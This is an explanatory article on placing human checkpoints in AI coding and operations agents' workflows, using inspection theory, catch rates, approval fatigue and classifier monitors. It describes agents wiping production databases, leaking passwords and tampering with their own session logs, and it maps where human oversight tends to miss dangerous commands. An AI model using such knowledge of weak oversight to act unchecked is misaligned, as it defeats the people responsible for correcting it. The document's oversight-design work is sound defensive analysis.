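# Where in an agent's workflow human checkpoints do the most good

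## An agent's workflow and the points where a person can check it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. A coding agent writes and changes programs by searching a company's code, editing files and running tests. An operations agent looks after running systems, such as the servers behind a website, by tracing the causes of outages, restarting services and changing settings. Either can do real damage, because its commands have the same effect as an employee's. Companies therefore set up checkpoints, points in the work where a person can inspect what the agent is doing and stop it, change it or learn from it. Nobody has time to inspect everything an agent does, so a team has to decide which checkpoints deserve a person's attention.

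The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command, and returns the results to the model, which then picks the next step. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying that can run to dozens of actions. Since actions pass through the harness, it can also pause and wait for a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the harness, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from ability, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action.

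### One task, from request to live system

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they click the payment button twice. A developer asks a coding agent, in ordinary English, to fix this. The agent reads the relevant files and may first write a plan: give each payment a unique number, store that number in the database, refuse a second payment with the same number, and add a test. It then edits the payment code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. To try the fix on realistic data, it may look up a database password, connect to the database and delete some old records.

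When the tests pass, the agent makes a commit, a saved set of changes with a short description. The commit sits on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the team's shared code untouched. To get it into the shared code, the agent opens a pull request, a page where colleagues can view, comment on and approve the proposed changes. The main part of that page is the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A merge adds the changes to the shared code. The payment page behaves the same for customers until deployment, which puts the new version on the servers they use. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, while others wait for a person to start the deployment.

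Claude Code records the session by writing each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's computer. Researchers call such a record a trajectory. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an account of what the agent read, changed, ran and abandoned.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) describes an agent that opens a draft pull request, works in the background without the developer having to watch, and asks for a review when it has finished.

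### Six checkpoints on the path

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What the person can still prevent | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A written proposal | Everything the plan proposes | The agent has read files and perhaps run commands to explore |
| Action approval | One command, edit or call, before it runs | That action | All earlier actions |
| Interruption | Actions and results as they appear | The rest of the session | Everything up to the moment of stopping |
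| Merge review | The diff, the agent's description, test results | Faulty code entering the shared code | Every action of the session |
| Deployment approval | The version or set of changes about to go live | Harm from the new version to customers and live systems | The merge, and every action of the session |
| Sampled audit | The record of a finished session | Repeats in later sessions, and damage that is still spreading | Everything in the session, and often the deployment |

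At plan approval, the person reviews what the agent intends to do. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal, while the harness ordinarily blocks edits to the source code until the user agrees. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send the agent back to planning, or accept the plan. After accepting it, the user can either approve each edit or let the agent proceed without routine questions. A plan might include the line "clear the test database" without the command, so the person approving it cannot know whether the command will name the right database.

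Action approval shows the person the command itself. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Even then, the person may not be able to tell what a command will do. A deletion command may name its target through a variable, a placeholder that gets its value from somewhere else, so the text alone does not show which folder will be deleted. The agent also has to wait for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes to reduce this delay by having the harness hold the action in question and carry on with whatever does not depend on it. The person's attention also declines over many similar requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

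Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, where earlier versions started with manual approval. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most of the riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The harness goes back to prompting the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Users can also write rules that require their approval before particular commands, such as one that sends code to a shared server. Depending on the settings, a person may approve nearly every consequential action, a chosen few, or almost none.

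A rule that simply forbids an action is not a checkpoint, because no person inspects anything when it takes effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) calls setting such rules in advance "a priori control" and distinguishes it from planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing its output.

The person has to initiate an interruption. A Claude Code user can press Escape to cancel the running action, or type a correction, which the agent reads once its current actions finish. Interrupting only helps if someone is watching and understands what is going wrong in time. Cancelling a deletion partway through does not restore the files already deleted.

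According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals before merging, the approval of the developer who gave the agent the task does not count, so another person has to review the change. By default, automated jobs such as test runs also wait until someone clicks a button to allow them. These jobs run the proposed code before it is merged, and they can have access to secrets such as passwords and keys. Without the pause, an agent's change could expose a secret while the reviewer was still reading the diff.

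A person approving a deployment also has to consider timing. If a correct change would interrupt service for a few minutes, the team may want to hold it until the middle of the night.

In a sampled audit, a person chooses a fraction of the finished sessions and reads their records. The audit helps when the team acts on what it finds by withdrawing a permission, writing a new rule or replacing an exposed password before anyone misuses it. The auditor needs records that the agent has not altered, and Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent by default from writing to its own session files.

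### The operations agent's counterpart of a merge

An operations agent's work often begins with an alarm. *Working with DevOps Agent*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an agent (since renamed Ops Agent) that starts an investigation when it receives an incident ticket or an alert from a monitoring tool. The agent examines measurements, logs, code changes and deployment history, looking for the cause, and then proposes a fix. Its proposals name the exact operation, the resource it will affect and the steps for reversing it, and nothing runs until a person approves.

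Microsoft's *Run modes* gives an example from its operations agent. The agent reports that a service is slow because it is using too much memory, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers Approve and Deny buttons. In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and reports afterwards. The Microsoft and AWS examples are both action approvals, but the person gets an explanation of the likely effect as well as a command.

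A restart produces no pull request or merge. Infrastructure work does have a counterpart to the merge when a team describes its servers, databases and networks in text files and uses a program such as HashiCorp's Terraform to make the real infrastructure match. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides this work into write, plan and apply steps. In the write step, an engineer or an agent edits the files. In the plan step, Terraform lists what it would have to create, change or destroy. This step changes no real infrastructure, as HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains. The apply step makes the changes, normally after a person has typed "yes".

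A plan in HashiCorp's Terraform differs from an agent's plan, which is a prose statement of intent that the agent may depart from. A Terraform plan is a list of operations that the software calculates from the files and its information about the existing infrastructure. Reviewing it is therefore more like reading a diff than approving a proposal, but it can show consequences that the diff doesn't. For example, a one-word change in a file can force Terraform to destroy a database and create an empty one in its place, and the plan lists that destruction while the diff shows only the changed word.

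Teams that follow HashiCorp's advice review a first version of the list beside the pull request and a final version after the merge. The two can differ because a colleague may have merged another change or altered a server by hand in between.

### Checking code and checking actions

A merge reviewer checks the agent's code, but many of the agent's actions leave no trace in it. A person can check those actions by approving commands or reading the session record.

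While fixing the double payments, the agent might try to reset the data for its tests, connect to the live database by mistake and empty the table of orders. If it then fixed the bug correctly, the tests would pass and the diff would contain twenty sensible lines. A reviewer would approve the change because the diff doesn't show that the shop's orders are gone. The agent might also print the database password while looking for the cause of a connection error. That would leave the password in a log that other people can read, which the diff wouldn't show either. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by the agent of Replit, a coding platform, as a real case of irreversible error.

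Anthropic's list of actions that the classifier blocks by default includes many more that a diff may not show, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, granting someone new permissions, sending sensitive data to an outside address, and deploying to the live system. Some of these involve files that a reviewer could read, such as a deployment script. But often they are just commands, and after they run, a reviewer can find them only in the session record or the damaged system.

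Checking actions has the opposite weakness, because a session made up entirely of harmless steps can still produce a program that charges the wrong amount. Each edit is easy to undo and each test run is safe, so a person approving them may find nothing to refuse. Someone can find the mistake only by reading the finished change and checking whether it does what the shop needs.

The record of actions can also help with that judgement. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Fan, 2026) points out that a diff reveals little about how the code came about. Estes and colleagues describe what a trajectory could add: which solutions the agent tried and dropped, whether it saw the fault occur before it began editing, and whether "the tests pass" refers to the project's own tests or to a script the agent wrote for itself. Because raw trajectories are often too long to read during a review, Estes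 and colleagues propose putting short extracts next to the diff, each with a reference to the step it came from. A reviewer would still have to judge whether a passing test exercised the change at all.

### Measuring a checkpoint

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or defects reaching a checkpoint that the person there recognises. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or changes that the check wrongly stops. If 5 of 1,000 actions that come up for approval are harmful, a person who refuses 4 of those 5 and 20 of the 995 harmless ones has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of about 2%, but 20 of the 24 refusals are mistakes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses an AI model as the supervisor and instructs it that both kinds of error count against it, whether it breaks the work of an agent that would have succeeded or lets an agent make a mistake.

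A checkpoint's catch rate covers only what reaches that checkpoint. A merge reviewer who finds every defect in every diff has a catch rate of 100%, even if the agent emptied the orders table, because that deletion never came up for review. Any comparison between checkpoints also has to establish which harms reach each one, and whether they reach it in time for someone to prevent them.

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and someone noticing it. How much harm a delay does depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense. Claude Code copies a file before changing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. (Anthropic calls the copies "checkpoints", a different use of the word.) A bad edit is about as easy to undo after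 a week as after a minute, if nobody has built on it. When a database table is emptied, the loss can grow by the hour, because last night's backup does not contain this morning's orders. For actions like these, *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that reviewing afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable.

Designers can make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) favours drafts, trial runs and recycle bins over immediate, final effects. Staging applies the same idea to a whole session by keeping an agent's changes separate from the real files or systems until a person accepts them.

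Reviewer time is the time people spend attending to a checkpoint. It makes sense to count it over the whole task, since 60 approvals at ten seconds each take ten minutes, which might be enough to read a short diff carefully. The time the agent spends waiting is separate. A request that arrives just as the developer leaves for lunch may take ten seconds to answer but delay the work for an hour.

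## What theory predicts about where to inspect

Factory engineers were deciding where to put checks long before there were agents to supervise. A product passes through many stages on a production line, and any stage can introduce a defect. Inspecting after every stage is expensive, but if inspection happens only at the end, workers go on adding parts to products that are already ruined. In the 1960s, operations researchers began to calculate which arrangement costs least, counting the inspections, the wasted work and the defects that reach customers.

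### Inspection stations on a production line

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, studied where along a production line to inspect and what share of the items to inspect at each place. They proved that, under the cheapest program, the factory inspects either every item or none at each possible inspection point. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, reached the same answer for a line on which inspectors replace each defective item with a good one.

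The result follows because costs add up item by item. If inspecting an item costs 10 cents and saves 15 cents in later costs on average, the factory gains 5 cents per inspection and should inspect every item. If inspection saves only 8 cents, the factory loses 2 cents each time and should inspect none. When inspectors miss a fixed proportion of defects, each inspection is worth less, but the best choice is still to inspect either everything or nothing.

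Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, used the theorem to compute the cheapest plan for an imaginary assembly line with 48 operations. Each operation had a 5% chance of causing a repairable defect and a 2% chance of ruining the product. A repair cost $2 wherever on the line an inspector found the defect, and a defective product that left the factory cost $20. For a batch of 1,000 products, the costs connected with quality came to these totals:

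| Inspection stations | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| 1, at the end of the line | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
| 3 | $3,620 |
| 4 (the cheapest plan) | $3,580 |
| 6 | $3,599 |
| 10 | $3,740 |

A single inspection station at the end achieves about 94% of the possible saving. The exact position of the others hardly matters. Trippi tried four arrangements of six stations, and their costs differed by less than 0.1%. Having too many stations also adds fairly little to the cost, since ten cost only about 4% more than four.

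These numbers support merge review, the closest thing in an agent's workflow to a station at the end of the line, but only for some harms. Trippi assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect, that a late repair costs no more than an early one, and that a defective product hurts nobody until it leaves the factory. A faulty line of code on a branch meets the last condition, but a command that empties a live database doesn't, because customers feel the effect as soon as it runs. For that command, the end of the line is the moment before execution, so merge review comes too late.

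The best plan also changes with the cost of wasted work. When Trippi made each operation more expensive than the one before it, the cheapest plan went from 4 stations to 18, with most of them near the end, where a ruined product wastes the most money. Using only two stations would have cost $12,443, against $4,551 for the best plan. An agent that spends three hours building on a wrong assumption similarly wastes work, though an agent's time is cheaper than a factory's.

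Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, accounted for the fact that inspectors overlook things. They found that the best policy at each stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in the other. They also found exceptions, so a manager whose inspectors make mistakes can't count on a single cut-off.

### Inspect everything or nothing

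The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis* (the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*), gives a version of the rule that a manager can apply with a pencil. Let p be the fraction of incoming parts that are defective. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product because a bad part got into it. Inspecting costs k1 per part. Not inspecting costs p × k2 per part on average. The factory should therefore inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2, and no parts if it is smaller. (Replacing the bad part costs the same either way, so it drops out.)

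One of Deming's clients, a television manufacturer, tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit after assembly cost $30, so testing would save money if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The records showed one or two bad circuits in 10,000. The company was spending 30 cents to avoid an average loss of less than half a cent. Each television had 60 circuits, so the company wasted almost $18 per set, nearly a tenth of what the set cost to make.

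The answer was different at a New York bank, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. The break-even rate was 1 in 2,000, so by the formula the bank should check everything. But the formula doesn't account for missed errors, and Deming remarks that the person checking may find only half of them, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, each check prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = 25 cents of loss, so checking only breaks even. For critical work, Deming recommends having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results.

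The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a bad part always makes the product fail that test while a good part never does. It also assumes that the supplier's process is in "statistical control", meaning that the defect rate varies only by chance around a steady average.

Agents fit none of these assumptions well. A project's tests may pass even though the code is wrong, and many actions take effect without a final test. An agent's error rate also varies with the task, the state of the code and the model, which a vendor can replace overnight.

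When quality swings widely and unpredictably around the break-even point, which Deming calls a "state of chaos", he recommends rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 dissertation. Under these rules, an inspector checks every item if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and none if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the inspector tests 200 items from each batch, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the rest if any is bad.

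Managers who inspect everything hope to improve the process until they can stop. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, reviewed several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that practice followed the all-or-none rule and that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of those cases, the process never improved enough for inspection to stop. A team that introduces approvals "until the agent gets better" may likewise find that it always needs them.

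The assumption that all items are alike is easier to fix. Deming advises a factory with two suppliers to keep separate records for each. A team can likewise treat test runs, file edits and database commands as separate suppliers, each with its own rate of harmful actions and its own level of damage when one gets through. The all-or-none rule then becomes a list of permissions, with the harness always asking for approval before some kinds of action and never before others. Similarly, Baudin (2017) describes factories that accept shipments from proven suppliers unopened but inspect everything from new suppliers until their quality improves.

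Deming warns against the "inspect nothing" rule when the defect rate is unknown, which matters a good deal for agents. To use the rule, people must be confident from past behaviour that even the worst batch will have a defect rate below break-even, and they should still inspect some of the material.

### Asking before a single action

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single action. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that has a probability p of being harmful. If nobody checks it, the expected loss is p × (loss if found later). If the harness asks a person first, that person recognises a harmful command with probability d, the catch rate. The team then suffers only the smaller loss of having stopped it, such as a delay while the agent finds another way. With probability 1 − d the person lets it through, and the loss is the same as if nobody had asked. Subtracting one case from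 the other gives the condition for asking:

p × d × (loss if found later − loss if stopped now) > cost of asking

The difference in brackets is the avoidable loss. If the person catches everything and stopping costs nothing, the condition reduces to Deming's rule.

Suppose asking costs $1, which pays for 36 seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour, and the catch rate is 13.6%, as in an experiment on action approval. Suppose also that the avoidable loss is $100 for a bad edit in the agent's workspace, where someone can undo it, and $50,000 for deleted production data (the data a live service depends on). The table shows how likely harm must be before asking is worth the cost, and includes a much better reviewer for comparison.

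| Action | Break-even p at a catch rate of 13.6% | Break-even p at a catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace edit, $100 avoidable | 7.4%, or about 1 in 14 | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |
| Deleting production data, $50,000 avoidable | about 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 40,000 |

A reviewer who is six times better lowers the threshold by a factor of six, but the difference in stakes lowers it by a factor of 500. So even a careless approver is worth having for a command that could destroy production data, while a very attentive one isn't worth having for edits that go wrong one time in a hundred. Orsini's rules also call for inspecting everything in the first case, where a missed deletion costs 50,000 times as much as a check, and for sampling in the second, where a missed bad edit costs 100 times as much.

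These dollar amounts are assumptions, and the avoidable loss is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the other checkpoints. For example, the $100 for an edit could assume that merge review catches 80% of bad edits, which cost $20 each to fix, and that the other 20% reach customers and cost $420 each. The average is then 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $420 = $100. If the team abolished merge review, the avoidable loss would rise to $420, and asking before the edit would become worthwhile at a harm rate of about 1.8% instead of 7.4%. Adding a good merge review therefore makes approving edits beforehand less valuable. It doesn't change the value of approving a deletion, because the diff doesn't show the deletion.

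The cost of asking includes false alarms. If the person wrongly refuses 2% of harmless commands, and each wrong refusal wastes $10 of work, asking costs about $1.20 instead of $1. If anyone needs the result soon, the cost also includes the time the agent spends waiting.

A team with a fixed amount of attention can't do every check that passes this test. It should rank its checks by the expected loss each one avoids per minute of a person's time (p × d × avoidable loss, divided by the minutes) and work down the list until the time runs out. The ranking applies to whole plans and diffs as well as single commands. If a plan takes three minutes to read and a command takes thirty seconds, checking the plan has to prevent more than six times as much expected loss to rank ahead of checking the command.

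### Errors that build on one another

So far, this section has assumed that the harm from one action does not depend on what happened to the others. In an agent's session it often does. For example, an agent may misread a file, write code based on that misreading, and then edit that code ten steps later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Call that share a, the cost of a review c, the basic harm from an unreviewed action h, and the strength of the spread β. The average cost per action is then

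(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

If β is zero, errors don't spread and the cost is a straight line in a, so the cost is lowest when people review either every action or none. If errors do spread, the line curves upwards and the cost can be lowest at a point in between, a = (c − h) / (2βh). If h is 0.3 times the cost of a review and β is 1.5, a is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If h is greater than c, they should review all of them.

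The numbers are invented, but the possibility that it can be best to review only some actions is an important correction to the factory theory. The model treats all actions alike, so a team has to choose which fifth to review by another method, such as the expected-loss rule.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested late checks in a chain of AI agents that produced reports, using automatic checks on numbers in place of human reviewers. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived into the report, compared with 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with the same check after every handover between agents. This is not a clean test of timing, because the final check could detect an error but had no way to get it corrected, whereas a merge reviewer can send the work back. Even with frequent checks, a third of the detections led to an incomplete repair, in which the next agent left out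 the wrong number but failed to put in the right one, so a person who spots a mistake in an agent's work has to confirm that the agent fixed it.

A person who can check a long task only a few times has to choose when to do it. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) study an agent that builds something in stages while knowing only part of what its user wants. They assume that each review narrows the gap between the agent's understanding and what the user wants, that the gap widens again with every stage the agent works alone, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, reviews should be close together at first and then increasingly far apart.

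Moving a review one stage later lengthens the unsupervised stretch before it and shortens the one after it. If reviews cost the same at every stage, the best position would make the two stretches equal. Because later reviews cost more, the best position for each review is a little earlier, which makes the stretch after it longer than the one before. Luo and Ding tested this principle on agents writing literature reviews and building web pages, and report that the results supported it.

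This is the best theoretical case for plan approval, the earliest review, but the model covers only failures in which the agent gradually drifts away from what the user wants. It doesn't cover mistakes such as connecting to the wrong database, which an agent can make even when it understands the user perfectly.

The best spacing changes if the aim is to trace a fault back to the step that caused it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows that even spacing minimizes the worst-case error if the evidence fades at the same rate throughout. In a test with 20 steps and 3 checkpoints, checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41, against 0.77 when all three came early or late. The spacing of Trippi's four stations fell in between, with gaps of 10, 11, 13 and 14 operations.

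A team probably shouldn't spend long on this disagreement. Trippi found that small shifts hardly changed the total cost, and all three models assume that stages are broadly alike, which the steps of an agent's session are not. Fifty-nine commands may read files and run tests while the sixtieth changes the live database. If a person checks only every fifteenth step, they will catch the dangerous one only by luck.

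Builders handle this by tying inspections to events. Acumen's *Mandatory inspections*, part of an Australian guide for architects, describes points where construction must stop until someone has inspected or tested the work, usually because the next step will cover it up. For example, an inspector looks at the pipes before the concrete goes in, whenever that happens. For an agent, the equivalent is a pause before each step that nobody can undo.

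### A reviewer who tires

The expected-loss rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but with approval fatigue, each request also makes the person slightly worse at handling the others.

The rule can include that cost. Suppose the day's other requests together carry $400 in expected losses that review could prevent, and one more request lowers the catch rate on them by 0.2 percentage points. The additional expected loss is $400 × 0.002 = $0.80, so asking costs $1.80 rather than $1. A request expected to save just over $1 therefore does net harm, even though the person answering it might well have caught something.

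Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simulation around this effect. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a person, so lowering the threshold means asking more often. The person's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of requests already received:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

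The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability drops by 2 percentage points per request (the slope) until it reaches a floor, r_min, of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many difficult cases. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. An action in either of the last two groups counts as dangerous if the guard lets it run or the tired reviewer approves it.

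| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to send to the person | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Dangerous actions getting through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything lets more danger through than asking about two thirds or three quarters. The paper acknowledges that this follows directly from its fatigue curve. Turan assumed the curve and did not fit its capacity, slope or floor to real people. The result shows that more oversight can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but only experiments can establish whether they do, and how fast.

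The result also requires a guard that can tell risky actions from safe ones, because a limit on requests helps only when the requests it removes are mostly harmless. With a capacity of 25, the curve gives the equivalent of about 52 fully attentive reviews over the first 80 requests and 61 over all 125, so the last 45 requests add only 9. If the dangerous actions are evenly spread through the queue, sending 80 requests beats sending all 125 only when at least 63 of the 80 are dangerous. A random 80 would include about 53, so the team would do better to send everything.

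The 64% share doesn't carry over to ordinary coding work either, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous, while a coding agent mostly reads files and runs tests. If harmful actions are rare and the guard is reasonably accurate, the best share to send to a person will be far lower. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, so the simulation overstates the benefit of human oversight at every setting. With a starting catch rate near 13.6%, there is an even stronger case for requesting review only when the potential loss is large.

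The labels are also a problem. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions in three roles and got only moderate agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Human colleagues may well disagree too, and if they do, a catch rate means little until they agree on what counts as harmful.

A team can measure its own fatigue curve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad actions into approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Comparing the catch rate early and late in a long run of requests would give the team a measured curve to use instead of the one Turan assumed. The same framework proposes a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This can delay work, but a visible backlog is easier to manage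 than an unnoticed drop in the catch rate.

### What a sampled audit can find

A sampled audit doesn't interrupt the agent, and the team decides how much time people spend on it. Whether it finds a problem depends mostly on how often the problem repeats.

Suppose auditors read a randomly chosen share s of all sessions and recognise a bad session with probability d when they read one. The chance of catching any particular bad session is s × d, and the chance of missing it is 1 − s × d. The chance of missing all k bad sessions is that number multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of finding at least one is

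1 − (1 − s × d)^k

If auditors review 5% of sessions and catch 80% of the bad ones they review, s × d is 0.04, so they have a 4% chance of detecting any single bad session. The chance of detecting at least one is about even after 17 bad sessions and 87% after 50. On average, 25 bad sessions will have happened by the time auditors recognise one, plus any that happen while the records are waiting for review. That may be acceptable if each session leaves a small mess that someone can clean up. If each deletes $50,000 worth of production data, the average loss is $1.25 million. Audits are therefore better suited to frequent small harms than to rare large ones, for which a check before execution is more suitable.

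The formula assumes that the auditors have an independent chance of recognising the fault in each bad session they read. That's optimistic if all fifty sessions contain the same fault and the auditors don't know what it looks like. Suppose the 80% means that they always recognise four kinds of fault in five and never recognise the fifth. The chance of finding a fault that occurs in fifty sessions is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^50), or 74% instead of 87%, and extra sampling can't raise it above 80%. Adding a second auditor with different experience would help more than reading more records.

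A clean audit of a small sample is weak evidence that bad sessions are rare. If a share p of all sessions is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all good is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after n clean observations, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A team that runs 1,000 sessions a week and finds nothing wrong in 50 of them can be confident only that fewer than 6% are bad, so there could still be nearly 60 bad sessions that week. If auditors catch only a share d of the bad sessions they read, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), or 7.5% if they miss a fifth. Six clean weeks lower it to about 1.25%, provided that nobody changed the model, the instructions or the permissions during that time.

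The rule of three also shows why a good record can't justify dropping approval for the most dangerous commands. In the worked example, asking for approval before a possible deletion of production data was worthwhile if more than about 1 in 6,800 such commands was harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, a team would need about 20,400 of these commands in a row without harm, all from the same agent under the same conditions. Few teams will collect that many. For workspace edits, where the break-even rate of harm is 7.4%, about 41 harmless edits in a row are enough, and a busy agent can make that many in a day.

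An audit can measure the rate of bad sessions without revealing which of the unread ones are bad. Deming demonstrates this with a container of red and white balls, from which a batch is drawn at random and then a sample is drawn from the batch. As long as the share of red balls in the container stays fixed, the number of reds in the sample is independent of the number left in the batch, so using the sample to decide whether to inspect the rest is no better than tossing a coin. The same is true of agent sessions if faults occur independently at a steady rate. But faults often share a cause, such as a misconfigured permission or a bad instruction file, and then finding one is a reason to search every other session for the same commands.

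The easiest improvement is to stop sampling sessions evenly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions are bad, and a reviewer has time to read 50. Suppose also that 100 of the sessions touched live systems or passwords, and that these include 8 of the 10 bad ones.

| How the team chooses 50 sessions | Bad sessions it can expect to catch | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.4 | 34% |
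| 40 from the risky group, 10 from the rest | 2.6 | 96% |
| All 50 from the risky group | 3.2 | 98% |

The auditors read the same amount in each case and catch 80% of the bad sessions they read. If bad sessions were spread evenly across the groups, concentrating on one group would do no worse than choosing sessions at random. It would do worse if the grouping were systematically wrong and the bad sessions collected where nobody looks. Reserving ten audits for the supposedly safe group sacrifices little and gives the team a chance of noticing the error.

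A program can do some of the sorting. Deming describes giving every part a cheap test, then giving a thorough test to those that fail. If the cheap test costs 10 cents, the thorough one costs $1.20 and 40% of parts need both, the average cost per part falls from $1.20 to 58 cents. Deming requires the cheap test to be strict enough that it never passes a part the thorough test would reject. No AI classifier that screens session records can be guaranteed to meet that condition, so a person should also review some of the sessions it passes.

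Uneven sampling distorts the estimated rate of bad sessions. The team that reads 40 risky sessions and 10 others can expect about 5% of those 50 to be bad, although only 1% of all sessions are. To estimate the overall rate, it has to calculate the rate in each group and weight it by that group's share of all sessions.

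## Experiments on approving actions one at a time

The 13.6% catch rate in the worked examples comes from an experiment by Anthropic. The rate is low, and it matters a lot whether it applies to people in general or only to those in the experiment.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

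Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
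| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check every command as a backup to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to catch.

This changes the earlier calculation about deleting production data. With no other check, asking a person was worth $1 if more than about 1 in 6,800 such commands was harmful. After the classifier has screened the commands, a person like these testers prevents only 6 more of every 1,053 harmful commands, so asking is worth $1 only if more than about 1 in 285 is harmful. A reviewer who caught half of what the classifier missed would lower the threshold to about 1 in 2,750. A team with a good classifier therefore gains little from a reviewer who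 approves commands routinely, but a fair amount from one who reads them carefully.

People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, the testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. Cutting the number of requests might raise a team's refusal rate from 5% back to 17%, a worthwhile improvement, but the team would still approve most dangerous commands.

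### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the article announcing auto mode as the default. It also built the classifier, and its definition of a dangerous command may well match the list of actions the classifier is designed to block. This is a reason to doubt the 89% more than the 13.6%, because the testers had no such list.

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The test conditions are a bigger concern. None of the testers could lose anything of their own, and some may have reasoned that deleting files in a practice environment does no harm. A developer whose own work is on the machine would probably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, so the conditions could have biased the result in either direction.

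Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average doesn't show how much testers differed in their chance of noticing one. Every tester may have had about a one in seven chance, or one tester in seven may read everything while the rest read nothing. In the second case, a team could do much better by finding its careful reader and sending the risky requests to that person. An experiment with several planted commands per tester could distinguish between these possibilities.

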